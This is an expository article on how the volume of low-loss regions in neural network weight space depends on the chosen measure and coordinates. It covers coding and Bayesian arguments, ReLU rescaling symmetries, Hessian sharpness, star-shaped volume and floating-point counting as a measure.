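# How Neural Network Basin Volume Depends on the Measure and the Parameterization

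## Low-loss regions, measures, and why volume was linked to generalization

The basin volume of a neural network is the size of the set of weights, around those found by training, for which the network still fits its training data well. Researchers have been interested in it since the early 1990s because large basins seemed to go together with good performance on new data. The strongest version of this idea, the volume hypothesis, is that networks generalize mainly because good solutions fill more of weight space than poor ones do. The hypothesis remains unsettled. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) set out to reconcile experiments that had reached opposite conclusions about it.

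A region of weight space has a volume only after we choose a measure, which is a rule for assigning volumes to regions. Changing the coordinates used to describe the weights can greatly change that volume, even though every network still behaves the same way.

### Networks and the regions around them

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable constants, called weights and biases. Setting all of them defines a function, which might take the 784 pixel values of a small image and return a probability for each of the ten digits. A complete setting of the constants, written $w$, is a point in weight space, which has one dimension per constant. The network's architecture maps each point to a function. Many points map to the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units together with all their connections changes $w$ but leaves every output the same.

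Training adjusts the weights $w$ to fit a training set of inputs and their correct outputs. The training loss $L(w)$ measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones. The usual training method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), starts from random weights and takes many small steps to reduce the loss. A network that generalizes has low test error, which is the fraction of wrong answers on examples not used in training.

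Low training loss does not guarantee low test error. Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, showed this even for a logistic regression with 784 weights and one bias, trained on 800 images of handwritten zeros and ones. The model learned to tell the digits apart when trained on the true labels, but when the labels were random it memorized all 800 and could only guess on new images. Two networks can also fit the same training data but perform differently on the test set. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, produced such pairs by training one network on a clean dataset and another on the same dataset plus extra images with wrong labels. The second network also fits the clean data but generalizes badly, so something other than the loss on that data must distinguish the two.

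The candidate here is the room around each solution. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, gave the standard formal version. Take a trained network $w^*$ and a tolerance $\epsilon > 0$. The low-loss region is the largest connected set of points that contains $w^*$ and satisfies

$$L(w) < L(w^*) + \epsilon.$$

With a single weight and a loss of $\tfrac{1}{2}hw^2$, the low-loss region is an interval of length $2\sqrt{2\epsilon/h}$, so multiplying the curvature $h$ by 100 divides the width by 10. In many dimensions, small differences in width compound. The smallest network that Pakman and colleagues studied has 75,958 weights, and making a region 1% wider in each of 75,958 directions multiplies its volume by about $10^{328}$.

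Researchers choose the tolerance. Fan and colleagues counted points with a loss below 0.1 in most of their experiments and below 0.01 in a task where typical losses were much smaller, and they found that their comparisons mostly held at other thresholds. Some methods also restrict the region's shape. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) measures a region that contains only points connected to $w^*$ by a straight line that stays inside the region.

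"Basin" usually means a low-loss region, but it can also mean a basin of attraction, which *Why Flatness Does and Does Not Correlate with Generalization* (Zhang, Reid and colleagues, 2021) defines as the set of starting weights from which training ends up at a given function. Most of those starting weights have high loss, so they lie outside the low-loss region. From here on, "basin" means only the low-loss region.

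### Measures, densities and two ways of comparing distributions

A measure assigns a size to every region so that the sizes of non-overlapping pieces add up to the size of the whole. For example, length is a measure on the line. It gives the intervals from 0 to 1 and from 3 to 4 the same size, and the whole line has infinite length. Lebesgue volume extends length to area, volume and higher dimensions, and it counts every unit of weight space equally.

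A probability distribution is also a measure, with a total of 1. Under the standard bell curve, the interval from 0 to 1 has size 0.34 and the interval from 3 to 4 has size 0.0013. The intervals are equally long, but their sizes under this measure differ by a factor of about 260.

When weights can take only discrete values, the size of a region can be measured by counting the settings inside it. Pakman and colleagues worked with networks whose weights are each +1 or −1. A network with $N$ such weights has $2^N$ possible settings, which for their smallest network is a number with 22,866 digits. Counting is still a choice of measure because it counts every setting equally, and they accordingly describe it as a uniform prior over the weights.

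For continuous weights, the usual way to specify a measure is through a density $p(w)$, the amount of size per unit of weight space near the point $w$. The size of a region $R$ is then

$$\mu(R) = \int_R p(w)\,dw.$$

Lebesgue volume has density 1 everywhere. A prior is a probability distribution over weights, fixed before seeing the training data, and is often the distribution used to initialize the network. The prior mass of a region is the probability that a draw from the prior lands in it. High density does not imply large mass, since a narrow spike can have an enormous density at its peak and hold almost no mass.

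KL divergence measures how far one distribution $Q$ is from another distribution $P$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \int Q(w)\,\log\frac{Q(w)}{P(w)}\,dw.$$

With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. Let $P$ be a bell curve centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and let $Q$ be a narrower bell curve with the same center. The divergence of $Q$ from $P$ is 1.8 nats if $Q$ has a standard deviation of 0.1, and 4.1 nats if it has a standard deviation of 0.01. Stretching the coordinates changes both densities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same and the divergence does not depend on the coordinates.

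Fisher information applies the same idea to a model's predictions. Let $p_w(y)$ be the probability that a model with parameters $w$ gives to an outcome $y$. The Fisher information is the matrix

$$F(w) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_w}\!\left[\nabla_w \log p_w(y)\,\nabla_w \log p_w(y)^{\top}\right],$$

and it tells how fast the predicted distribution changes as the parameters change. As the derivation in *Brain-like Variational Inference* (2024) makes explicit, a small step $\delta$ moves the predictions by a KL divergence of about $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^{\top}F(w)\,\delta$. A biased coin is the simplest example. If its parameter is the probability of heads, $\theta$, the Fisher information is $1/(\theta(1-\theta))$, which is 4 for a fair coin and about 101 for a coin that lands heads once in a hundred throws. The same tiny step in $\theta$ therefore changes the second coin's behavior some 25 times as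 much. Equal distances between parameters need not be equal distances between predictions.

### The coding argument

In 1993, Hinton and van Camp's *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* connected generalization to the length of a message. Suppose a sender has a set of inputs with their correct outputs, and a receiver has only the inputs. The sender could transmit the outputs directly, or train a network and transmit its weights plus a correction for each output the network gets slightly wrong. The minimum description length principle, which Hinton and van Camp took from the statistician Jorma Rissanen, is that the best model makes the total message shortest. The intuitive link to test error is that a network whose weights hold as much information as the training outputs may have only copied them, while one that fits them with much less information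 must have found some regularity.

The number of bits needed to send a weight depends on how precisely it must be specified. Suppose a sender and receiver both know that the weight lies between −10 and 10. Sending it to the nearest 0.01 means picking one of 2,000 values, which takes 11 bits. Sending it to the nearest whole number means picking one of 20 values, which takes about 4.3 bits. Weights in a wide low-loss region can be rounded coarsely without harm, so they take fewer bits to send. Sending all the weights takes −log₂(V_box/V_range) bits, where V_box is the volume of the box within which rounding is harmless and V_range is the volume of the range that the sender and receiver agreed on.

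Hinton and van Camp wrote this down for any agreed distribution $P$. Rounding to steps of width $t$ gives each value a probability of about $t\,P(w)$, the width of a strip times its height, so the cost in nats is

$$-\log t - \log P(w).$$

If $t$ is the same for every weight and $P$ is a bell curve around zero, only the height of $P$ at each weight affects the message length, and minimizing that length amounts to weight decay, the already standard technique of penalizing the sum of the squared weights. They thought this wasteful because it uses bits to specify every weight at full precision, even where the network doesn't need it.

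Their remedy was to send noisy weights. Training produces a distribution $Q$ for each weight, wide where precision is unimportant. The sender uses random bits to pick an exact value $w$ from $Q$ and transmits it using the code length above. Once the receiver has the weights and the corrections, it can reconstruct the training outputs, rerun the same learning algorithm to recover $Q$, and work out which random bits the sender used. The message therefore also communicates those bits, so their length, $-\log t - \log Q(w)$, is subtracted from the code length. The step width $t$ cancels, and the average net length is $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$.

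The width of $Q$ replaces the arbitrary precision, but the description length still depends a good deal on $P$. Take two weights that tolerate the same noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1, one centered on 0 and the other on 3. If $P$ is centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the second weight takes 4.5 more nats to describe than the first. If $P$ has a standard deviation of 10, the difference shrinks to 0.045 nats. The two weights have the same width whichever $P$ is used. Hinton and van Camp let training adjust $P$, which they admitted made for "a funny kind of prior".

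A year later Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, tried to do without one. Their algorithm looks for a box in weight space, centered on the trained network and with edges parallel to the weight axes, throughout which the error stays tolerable. If $\Delta w_i$ is half the length of the box along weight $i$, the algorithm minimizes the training error plus a multiple of

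$$B = -\sum_i \log \Delta w_i,$$

which they read as the number of bits needed to describe the weights. In one test, each network had 200 noisy points from which to learn a rule that no method could apply with less than 9.27% error. Ten ordinary networks ended between 1.10 and 1.37 percentage points above that floor. Ten with the new penalty, starting from the same weights, ended between 0.00 and 0.25 points above it. The penalty clearly helped, though it also switched off all but one hidden unit, so the test cannot separate the benefit of a large box from that of a smaller network.

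Hochreiter and Schmidhuber considered it an advantage that their method needs no "good" prior. But $B$ includes a precision and no range, and the number of digits depends on both. Leaving out the range is harmless only if the range is the same for every network being compared and equal intervals within it are weighted equally, meaning that the measure is Lebesgue volume in the given coordinates. Using a box also makes the result depend on how the low-loss region is oriented relative to the axes. In two dimensions, a low-loss strip of length 1 and width 0.01 that runs along an axis fills its box. Rotating the strip by 45 degrees leaves its area unchanged, but the largest axis-aligned box at its center then has 1/200 of that area.

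In a 1997 article, the same two researchers removed the box from the definition and called a minimum flat if it lies in a large connected region of weight space where the error barely changes. Most later work started from this definition. Dinh and colleagues suspect that the trouble with flatness began with this change. Hinton and van Camp's argument concerned a KL divergence, which does not depend on coordinates, but the volume that replaced it does. The original KL form has held up better. The objective in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (2017), derived from a theorem that gives an upper bound on test error, has essentially the same form as Hinton and van Camp's, including the prior.

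### The Bayesian argument

Bayesian statistics leads to volume from another direction. Instead of settling on one $w$, it assigns every $w$ a probability in the light of the training data $D$, the posterior:

$$p(w\,|\,D) = \frac{p(D\,|\,w)\;p(w)}{p(D)}.$$

Here $p(w)$ is the prior density, and $p(D\,|\,w)$, the likelihood, is the probability that the network with weights $w$ gives to the correct training outputs. For the usual classification loss, averaged over $n$ training examples, the likelihood is $e^{-nL(w)}$. If the loss is close to some value $L$ throughout a region $R$, the region's share of the posterior is roughly

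$$P(R\,|\,D) \approx \frac{e^{-nL}}{p(D)} \times P(R),$$

where $P(R)$ is its prior mass. For two regions with the same loss everything cancels except the prior masses. A Bayesian prediction averages over the whole posterior, so the larger region has the greater say in it. *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020) contains the modern form of the claim: the points of highest posterior density may generalize poorly, but the solutions that generalize well hold the most posterior mass. That last part is an empirical claim about networks. Bayes' rule on its own gives no assurance that the heavier region is the better one.

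MacKay brought the argument into neural network research in 1992 with *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets*. He ranked whole models by their evidence, $p(D)$, which is the probability that a model gives to the training data, averaged over its prior. The evidence is approximately the likelihood of the best fit times an "Occam factor". For one weight with a uniform prior, the Occam factor is the width of the interval that remains plausible given the data, divided by the width of the prior. If the prior allows an interval of length 20 and the data narrow it to 0.2, the factor is 1/100. The negative logarithm of this factor is the code length described earlier, which depends on the weight's precision relative to its range. *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding* (Honkela and Valpola, 2004) made the link exact by showing that the same cost function is both the length of a message with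 a refund and a bound on the evidence.

MacKay's Bayesian approach depends explicitly on a measure, because the posterior requires a prior. MacKay counted two networks with identical architectures but different priors as different models. The choice of prior also mattered in practice. Across about a hundred networks that MacKay fitted to one dataset, the evidence correlated closely with test error. The correlation was much poorer under a cruder weight-decay scheme that forced all the weights to decay at the same rate, which amounted to using a different prior. MacKay also acknowledged that no theory yet connected the evidence to generalization.

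Smith and Le found a similar agreement in their logistic regression. With true labels, the evidence, computed from the training data alone, was best at the same strength of weight decay that gave the lowest test loss. In their approximation, each direction in which the loss has curvature $\lambda_i$ lowers the log evidence by $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(\lambda_i/\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the weight decay and sets the width of the prior. Curvature therefore matters only relative to the prior. As $\lambda$ goes to zero, the prior spreads evenly over an infinite space and the penalty becomes infinite for every network. Two regions of the same weight space can still be compared by the ratio of their Lebesgue volumes.

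Later writers often leave the measure unstated. According to *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020), good solutions in flat regions take up much more volume than bad ones with the same loss, which is part of why training finds them so easily. Such a claim has a definite meaning only if it specifies the measure used to compare the regions around two trained networks with equal training loss.

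## How a change of coordinates changes the volume

The same network can be described by different sets of numbers. For example, a program can store a variance or its logarithm, and it can store a list of weights directly or as a length and a direction, without changing what the network computes. Lebesgue volume does depend on these choices, and calculus gives the exact size of the effect.

### The change-of-variables rule

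Let a smooth, invertible map $\varphi$ turn the old coordinates $w$ of each point into new coordinates $\psi = \varphi(w)$. Close to any one point $\varphi$ is almost linear. The matrix of that linear map is the Jacobian $J(w)$, whose entries are the derivatives $\partial\psi_i/\partial w_j$. It sends a tiny cube to a slanted box with $|\det J(w)|$ times the cube's volume. Adding up the boxes that come from a region $R$ gives the region's volume in the new coordinates:

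$$\mathrm{vol}_\psi(R) = \int_R |\det J(w)|\,dw.$$

With a single coordinate, the determinant is the derivative. For example, if $\psi = w^3$, the intervals from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 in $w$ are equally long, but their lengths in $\psi$ are 1 and 7.

Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, worked through a milder case, a map that multiplies every coordinate by 3. In $d$ dimensions its determinant is $3^d$ everywhere, or about $10^{37,883}$ for a network with 79,400 weights. Comparisons between regions' volumes don't change, because every volume grows by the same factor. A reparameterization can reverse a comparison between two regions only if its determinant varies from place to place, as it does for the cube.

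Unlike its volume, a region's probability is the same in any coordinates, because the probability density is multiplied by the reciprocal factor, $1/|\det J|$. The same correction works for volume. Anyone who thinks $w$ is the right coordinate system can work in $\psi$, weight each unit of space by $1/|\det J|$, and recover the volume in $w$. Kristiadi and colleagues point out that the inconsistencies appear when people switch coordinates and drop the weighting. The correction does not settle which coordinates should have a weight of 1.

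It also does not address symmetries, which Kristiadi and colleagues distinguish from reparameterizations and leave aside. A reparameterization connects two spaces, each with its own loss function, and the points $w$ and $\varphi(w)$ describe the same network. A symmetry $T$ maps one weight space to itself, and $w$ and $T(w)$ are different settings of the weights that compute the same function. A constant determinant is harmless in a reparameterization but not in a symmetry, because the regions around $w$ and $T(w)$ are in the same space, under the same measure, and their volumes differ by a factor of that determinant.

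### A coin in three coordinate systems

The coins from the discussion of Fisher information are enough to reverse a comparison. Let a coin have heads probability $p$, and let its neighborhood be every coin within a KL divergence of 0.0001 nats. The neighborhood plays the part of a low-loss region, since it contains the coins that behave almost like the given one. Moving the probability by $\delta$ produces a divergence of about $\delta^2/(2p(1-p))$, so to leading order the half-width of the neighborhood is

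$$\delta = \sqrt{2(0.0001)\,p(1-p)}.$$

The interval has length 0.0071 for a fair coin and 0.0014 for a coin with $p = 0.01$, so the fair coin has five times the volume. The next term in the expansion makes the second interval slightly lopsided but barely changes its length.

Each coin can also be described by its log-odds, $\ell = \log(p/(1-p))$. The derivative of $\ell$ with respect to $p$ is $1/(p(1-p))$, which is also the coin's Fisher information. Changing coordinates from $p$ to $\ell$ therefore stretches the biased coin's neighborhood about 25 times as much as the fair coin's, so the biased coin now has five times the fair coin's volume. Using the odds, $p/(1-p)$, as the coordinate gives a third ratio.

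| Coordinate | Half-width, fair coin | Half-width, $p = 0.01$ | Fair ÷ biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.0071 | 0.0014 | 5 |
| Odds | 0.028 | 0.0014 | 20 |
| Log-odds | 0.028 | 0.142 | 1/5 |

The neighborhoods contain the same coins in every row. The coordinates are also natural choices. Most people would describe a coin by its probability, and the smallest possible classifier, a single bias feeding the usual logistic output, stores the log-odds.

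The factor of five compounds with the number of parameters. Consider a model made of 1,000 independent coins, all fair or all with $p = 0.01$. Divergences of independent coins add, so the neighborhood is an ellipsoid whose volume is proportional to the product of its 1,000 half-widths. In probabilities, the neighborhood of the fair coins has about $10^{701}$ times the volume of the neighborhood of the biased coins, and in log-odds the ratio is inverted.

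### Rescaling the layers of a ReLU network

Coins have no symmetry that matters here. Many networks do. In a ReLU network each hidden unit computes a weighted sum $z$ of its inputs and passes on $\max(0, z)$. For any positive $a$, $\max(0, az) = a\max(0, z)$, so multiplying all the weights into a hidden layer by $a$ makes the layer's outputs $a$ times as large, and dividing all the weights out of it by $a$ cancels the change. Write $W_1$ for the $n_1$ weights going in and $W_2$ for the $n_2$ weights going out. The map

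$$T_a(W_1, W_2) = (aW_1,\; W_2/a)$$

is a symmetry. It stretches $n_1$ coordinates by $a$ and shrinks $n_2$ coordinates by $a$, so its Jacobian determinant, as Dinh and colleagues noted, is

$$\det T_a = a^{\,n_1 - n_2}.$$

A network without biases that has 784 inputs, 100 hidden units and 10 outputs has $n_1 = 78{,}400$ and $n_2 = 1{,}000$. With $a = 2$, the determinant is $2^{77,400}$, or about $10^{23,300}$. Any low-loss neighborhood around the original weights therefore has a counterpart around the rescaled weights that contains the same functions and has about $10^{23,300}$ times the volume. Including biases changes the exponent only slightly, because each hidden unit's bias scales with its incoming weights, which adds 100 to $n_1$, and the output biases stay the same.

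The first layer holds nearly all the weights, so doubling it increases the volume almost as much as making the region twice as wide in every direction would. The rescaled network is artificial, since training does not double layers this way, and the determinant alone is no evidence of how much the layers of separately trained networks differ in scale. But even with $a = 1.01$, the factor is about $10^{334}$. When two trained networks differ in volume, we can rule out layer scale as the explanation only if the difference is larger than ordinary differences in layer scale could produce.

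*Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2020) describes rescaling one unit at a time, by multiplying all the weights into the unit by a positive number $a$ and dividing all the weights out of it by $a$. In the example network, each hidden unit has 784 weights going in and 10 coming out, so rescaling one unit multiplies volumes by $a^{774}$. The layer-wide map uses the same $a$ for all 100 hidden units, but each unit can have its own, so the settings that compute the same function form a surface with at least 100 dimensions.

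### Why every low-loss region has infinite volume

Since $a$ can take any positive value, this surface is unbounded, and the network computes the same function everywhere on it. Dinh and colleagues used this to prove that in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the low-loss region around any minimum with $W_1 \neq 0$ and $W_2 \neq 0$ has infinite Lebesgue volume, however small the tolerance $\epsilon$.

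Because the loss is continuous, the low-loss region contains a cube centered on the minimum. Let the cube have side length $2r$ and volume $v$, with $r$ small enough that no point of the cube has $W_1 = 0$. For each $a$, the map $T_a$ carries the cube to a box in which the loss takes the same values. The box varies continuously with $a$ and is the original cube at $a = 1$, so the boxes together form a connected set and all lie in the same low-loss region.

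The box at $a$ has volume $v\,a^{n_1-n_2}$, which grows without bound as $a \to \infty$ if $n_1 > n_2$, and as $a \to 0$ if $n_1 < n_2$. In both cases, a region that contains the boxes for all $a > 0$ has infinite volume.

If $n_1 = n_2$, every box has volume $v$ and the argument needs another step. Let $m$ be the largest absolute value among the entries of $W_1$ at the minimum. At every point of the cube the largest first-layer weight lies between $m - r$ and $m + r$. Dinh and colleagues choose

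$$a = 2\,\frac{m + r}{m - r},$$

so at every point of the box the largest first-layer weight is at least $2(m + r)$, which is more than any point of the cube can have. The box and the cube are disjoint. Applying $T_a$ again gives another disjoint box, and so on without end, and infinitely many disjoint boxes of volume $v$ have infinite total volume. In a network with one weight per layer, both equal to 1, and with $r = 0.1$, the cube is a square of side 0.2 and $a$ is about 2.44. The first box is 0.49 wide and 0.08 high, the second is wider and flatter, and each has an area of 0.04.

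The argument applies equally to a network that generalizes and to one that has memorized random labels. The whole region has infinite volume in both cases, so their volumes cannot be used to rank the networks. Dinh and colleagues add that a similar proof covers deeper ReLU networks.

The theorem does not apply when training penalizes large weights. Suppose the loss is never negative and training minimizes $L(w) + \lambda\|w\|^2$. Every point where this total is below $c$ lies within a distance $\sqrt{c/\lambda}$ of the origin, so the region has finite volume. Rescaling is also no longer a symmetry of the total. For networks with one hidden layer and one output, *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2026) shows that exactly one rescaling of a minimizer is itself a minimizer, and that there each hidden unit's incoming weights have the same Euclidean length as its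 outgoing weight. The finite volume depends on $\lambda$, and the low-loss region of the unpenalized loss around the same network still has infinite volume.

### Curvature

Many researchers measure flatness through the Hessian, the matrix $H$ of second derivatives of the loss, whose eigenvalues are the curvatures in different directions. It describes only the immediate surroundings of the minimum, so infinite regions are no obstacle. But rescaling changes it too. Dinh and colleagues derive

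$$H(T_a(w)) = D\,H(w)\,D, \qquad D = \begin{pmatrix} a^{-1}I_{n_1} & 0 \\ 0 & a\,I_{n_2}\end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose we multiply the first layer's weights by $a$ and divide the second layer's by $a$, without changing the function the network computes. Second derivatives within the first layer are then divided by $a^2$, those within the second layer are multiplied by $a^2$, and the mixed ones don't change. For example, if a network computes $w_2 w_1 x$ and has the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(w_1w_2 - 1)^2$, every point $(w_1, w_2) = (b, 1/b)$ is a perfect fit. One curvature there is zero, along the curve of equivalent weights. The other is $b^2 + 1/b^2$, which is 2 at $b = 1$ and about 100 at $b = 10$, even though the function is the same.

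In general, wherever the Hessian is not zero, rescaling can make the largest curvature as large as one likes. A minimum with only a few steep directions could still count as a wide valley, so Dinh and colleagues also prove a stronger result. If $r$ curvatures are nonzero and the smallest layer has $n_{\min}$ weights, rescaling can make at least $r - n_{\min}$ of them as large as one likes. In the 784-100-10 network, the smallest layer has 1,000 weights, so this result applies to all but at most 1,000 of the nonzero curvatures.

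Rescaling can also change another common measure, the highest loss within a fixed distance of the minimum. If we shrink the first layer until its norm equals that distance, the ball around the network includes a point where the whole first layer is zero. At that point the network's output doesn't depend on its input, so its loss is at least that of the best constant prediction.

When the loss is close to quadratic, the low-loss region is an ellipsoid with volume proportional to $(\det H)^{-1/2}$, and the formula for the transformed Hessian gives the factor $a^{n_1-n_2}$ again. But the determinant is zero whenever a continuous symmetry creates a flat direction, so the formula gives an infinite volume. Sareen, Pedramfar and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks*, avoid this by multiplying only the nonzero curvatures, which measures volume "modulo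 symmetry directions". The result is finite, but it can still depend on the network's position along the symmetry. In the two-weight example, it amounts to the valley's width measured straight across, which is about seven times as large at $b = 1$ as at $b = 10$.

### Other coordinates for the same networks

Reparameterization works for every model and allows much more than rescaling, which works only with ReLU and a few similar activation functions. If $w = g(\eta)$ for new coordinates $\eta$, the Hessian at a minimum becomes $\nabla g^{\top} H\, \nabla g$, so a suitable $g$ turns a sharp minimum into a flat one or the reverse. Dinh and colleagues construct maps that do this to one minimum without affecting the others. Such a map stretches a small ball around the chosen minimum, squeezes the shell around that ball to make room, and moves nothing farther out. Combining such maps can put any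 finite list of minima in any order of flatness.

Nobody trains networks in coordinates like these, and a defender of flatness could reasonably ask for an example from practice. Weight normalization is one. It replaces the vector $w$ of weights into a unit by a scale $s$ and a vector $v$, with

$$w = s\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}.$$

Only the direction of $v$ matters, so this reparameterization is not one-to-one. Rescaling $v$ leaves the network unchanged, a symmetry that the original weights may not have had. Doubling $v$ for a unit with 784 inputs multiplies volumes by $2^{784}$, about $10^{236}$, and no second layer shrinks to offset part of the growth. Dinh and colleagues conclude that under weight normalization every minimum has infinite volume, and each is equivalent to others that are arbitrarily sharp or flat.

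Kristiadi and colleagues describe a one-to-one version that keeps just the length and direction of $w$, like polar coordinates. It adds no symmetry, but its determinant varies. Suppose two patches of weight vectors cover the same directions and equally narrow ranges of length, one near length 1 and the other near length 2. The patches are equally large when measured in length and direction, but in the original 784 weights the second has $2^{783}$ times the volume of the first.

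The effect also shows up in model comparison. Kristiadi and colleagues trained a network in ordinary coordinates and computed the usual curvature-based approximation to its log evidence, which was −212.7. They then rewrote the trained network with weight normalization and repeated the calculation without correcting for the change of coordinates. The term that measures fit stayed at −143.4 because the network still computed the same function, but the total fell to −227.1. If the two versions were treated as different models, this gap of 14.4 nats would make one nearly two million times as probable as the other. Some of the gap comes from the extra parameters that weight normalization adds, and the rest comes from the Hessian determinant.

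### Star-shaped volume

In practice, researchers estimate the volume of only the star-shaped part of the low-loss region, which consists of the points that a straight line from $w^*$ reaches before the loss crosses the threshold. This part can have finite volume even when the full region's volume is infinite, because weights related by rescaling lie along a curve, and a straight line from $w^*$ soon leaves the low-loss region.

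Fan and colleagues suggest that this volume may also be less sensitive to rescaling than other measures of flatness. Their evidence is a calculation for the two-weight model. They take the low-loss region to be the band where $w_1w_2$ lies between $1 - s$ and $1 + s$, and calculate the area visible from the point $(b, 1/b)$ along straight lines that stay in the band. The visible region is symmetric at $b = 1$ and long and thin at larger $b$, but its area does not depend on $b$. For $s = 0.2$, the area is about 0.68 from every point on the curve $w_1w_2 = 1$, even though the whole band has infinite area. They leave open whether the result holds in higher dimensions.

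It does not, except in a special case. The map $T_a$ is linear, so it carries straight segments to straight segments, and it leaves the loss unchanged. A segment that runs from $w^*$ through low-loss points therefore becomes a segment that runs from $T_a(w^*)$ through low-loss points. The inverse map takes it back. So $T_a$ carries the star-shaped region around $w^*$ exactly onto the star-shaped region around $T_a(w^*)$, and

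$$V_{\text{star}}(T_a(w^*)) = a^{\,n_1-n_2}\;V_{\text{star}}(w^*).$$

In the two-weight model, $n_1 = n_2 = 1$, so the factor is 1. The volume is invariant because the two layers have the same number of weights, not because the region is star-shaped. In the next part of the same appendix, Fan and colleagues use a model with three weights in the first layer and one in the second, and its star-shaped volume grows as $a^2$. Their main network for handwritten digits has 784 inputs and hidden layers of 256 and 128 units. Doubling the first layer's weights and biases and halving the second layer's weights multiplies the star-shaped volume by about $10^{50,600}$.

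Most of their measurements avoid this factor for a different reason. They use filter normalization, which scales each random step by the size of the weights it perturbs. Rescaling a layer by $a$ also rescales the steps in that layer by $a$, so each walk crosses the threshold after the same number of steps. In effect, the procedure divides the star-shaped volume by a product of weight norms, one for each weight, and that product changes by the same factor $a^{n_1-n_2}$. The drawback is that each network gets its own unit of volume, so the results are not sizes of different regions under a single measure on weight space.

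The star-shaped region can also have infinite volume. *Flat oceans* (Lanzillotta and Hofmann, 2026) proves that moving the weights any distance along certain straight lines leaves a network's outputs on a dataset exactly the same. Each of these moves adds to a layer's weights a matrix that maps every input the layer receives from the dataset to zero. In the first layer those inputs are the data themselves, so if a pixel is blank in every training image, the weights attached to it can take any value without affecting the training loss, whatever the other weights are. The region then extends forever in those directions without narrowing, which makes its volume infinite. The same happens whenever there are fewer training images than pixels. For example, 60 images span at most 60 of 784 input directions, so the weights of each first-layer unit can change freely in at least 724 directions. An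 estimate from random walks will still be finite, because a random direction almost never lies entirely within the free ones.

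## Plain volume in weight space

A defender of plain volume can accept all of this and still answer that a network's weights have preferred coordinates, the ones in which training takes place. Whether training finds large regions is a question about a process that updates the weights in the form in which they are stored.

### Training and its coordinates

A step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ replaces $w$ with $w - \eta\nabla L(w)$. Suppose a program instead stores a positive weight as its logarithm, $u = \log w$, and takes gradient steps in $u$. The slope in $u$ is $w$ times the slope in $w$, and a small change in $u$ changes the weight by about $w$ times as much, so the weight moves by about $-\eta w^2 L'(w)$. If two weights of 10 and 0.1 have the same slope in $w$, the first moves about 10,000 times as far as the second, whereas in the original coordinates they would move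 equally far. The two parameterizations can express the same functions, but they train differently and may end at different ones.

Adding noise connects training to a measure more directly. Langevin dynamics adds random noise, equally strong in every direction, to each step of gradient descent. With small steps and enough time, the probability density of the weights approaches a multiple of $e^{-L(w)/T}$, where $T$ depends on the strength of the noise. This density is per unit of Lebesgue volume in the coordinates where the noise is equally strong in every direction. If two regions have the same constant loss, the process spends time in each in proportion to its Lebesgue volume. If the process ran on the logarithms of the weights instead, with equal noise in each logarithm, the time would be proportional to volume measured in the logarithms.

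SGD is noisy because it computes each gradient on a small random batch of the training data. Zhang, Saxe and colleagues (2018), in *Energy-entropy competition and the effectiveness of stochastic gradient descent in machine learning*, wrote SGD in Langevin form and found that near a minimum this noise is strongest in the directions of highest curvature. They argue that the weights therefore escape easily from narrow regions and settle in wide ones. Their measure of width uses the Hessian determinant. They describe the measure as unaffected by reparameterization, but under the rescaling formula, doubling one layer's weights and halving the next layer's multiplies the determinant by $2^{-2(n_1-n_2)}$.

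Unequal noise also breaks the exact link to volume because, as Scherlis and Belrose point out, the final density then no longer depends on the loss alone. Adam complicates this further by dividing each weight's step by a running average of the size of its recent gradients, so the effective unit of length differs from weight to weight and changes during training. Measuring volume in the trained coordinates is therefore better justified than measuring it in arbitrary ones, but the volume of a region still does not equal the probability that training ends there.

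### Counting stored settings

Another argument for plain volume is that computers store each weight in a fixed number of bits, so weight space is a finite grid. A region's size could then be the number of grid points inside it, as it is for the binary networks of Pakman and colleagues. If neighboring values of every weight are a distance $s$ apart, a region of volume $V$ in $N$ dimensions contains about $V/s^N$ grid points. Since $s^N$ is the same for every region, comparing volumes amounts to comparing counts.

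This works for integer formats, whose values are evenly spaced. But most networks train in floating point, which stores a sign, an exponent and a fraction with $M$ bits. The spacing of such numbers doubles every $2^M$ values, as *StatQAT* (2026) describes. In the usual 32-bit format there are about 8.4 million values between 1 and 2, and equally many between 2 and 4 or between 1/1024 and 1/512. Helcig, Killian and Alistarh (2026), in *SHq*, put the density of floating-point values at a multiple of $1/|w|$. Counting settings therefore leads to the measure

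$$\mu(R) = \int_R \prod_i \frac{1}{|w_i|}\,dw,$$

which is Lebesgue volume in the logarithms of the weights' magnitudes. The match is approximate, since the values that share an exponent are evenly spaced, as *any4* (2025) notes, and so are the values closest to zero.

Taken literally, the finite-precision argument supports a different measure, which also removes the rescaling problem. Doubling a floating-point number adds 1 to its exponent and leaves its fraction unchanged, so doubling one ReLU layer and halving the next maps stored settings one-to-one onto stored settings. If every number stays within the format's range, the regions around the original and rescaled networks contain exactly the same number of settings, however much their Lebesgue volumes differ.

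The drawback is odd behavior near zero. In the 32-bit format, about 2.5 million values lie between 0.9 and 1.1, and about 2.1 billion lie between −0.1 and 0.1. The intervals are equally wide, but the second counts for about 820 times as much. Three quarters of its values are smaller in magnitude than $10^{-10}$, and replacing them all with zero would rarely change a network's behavior.

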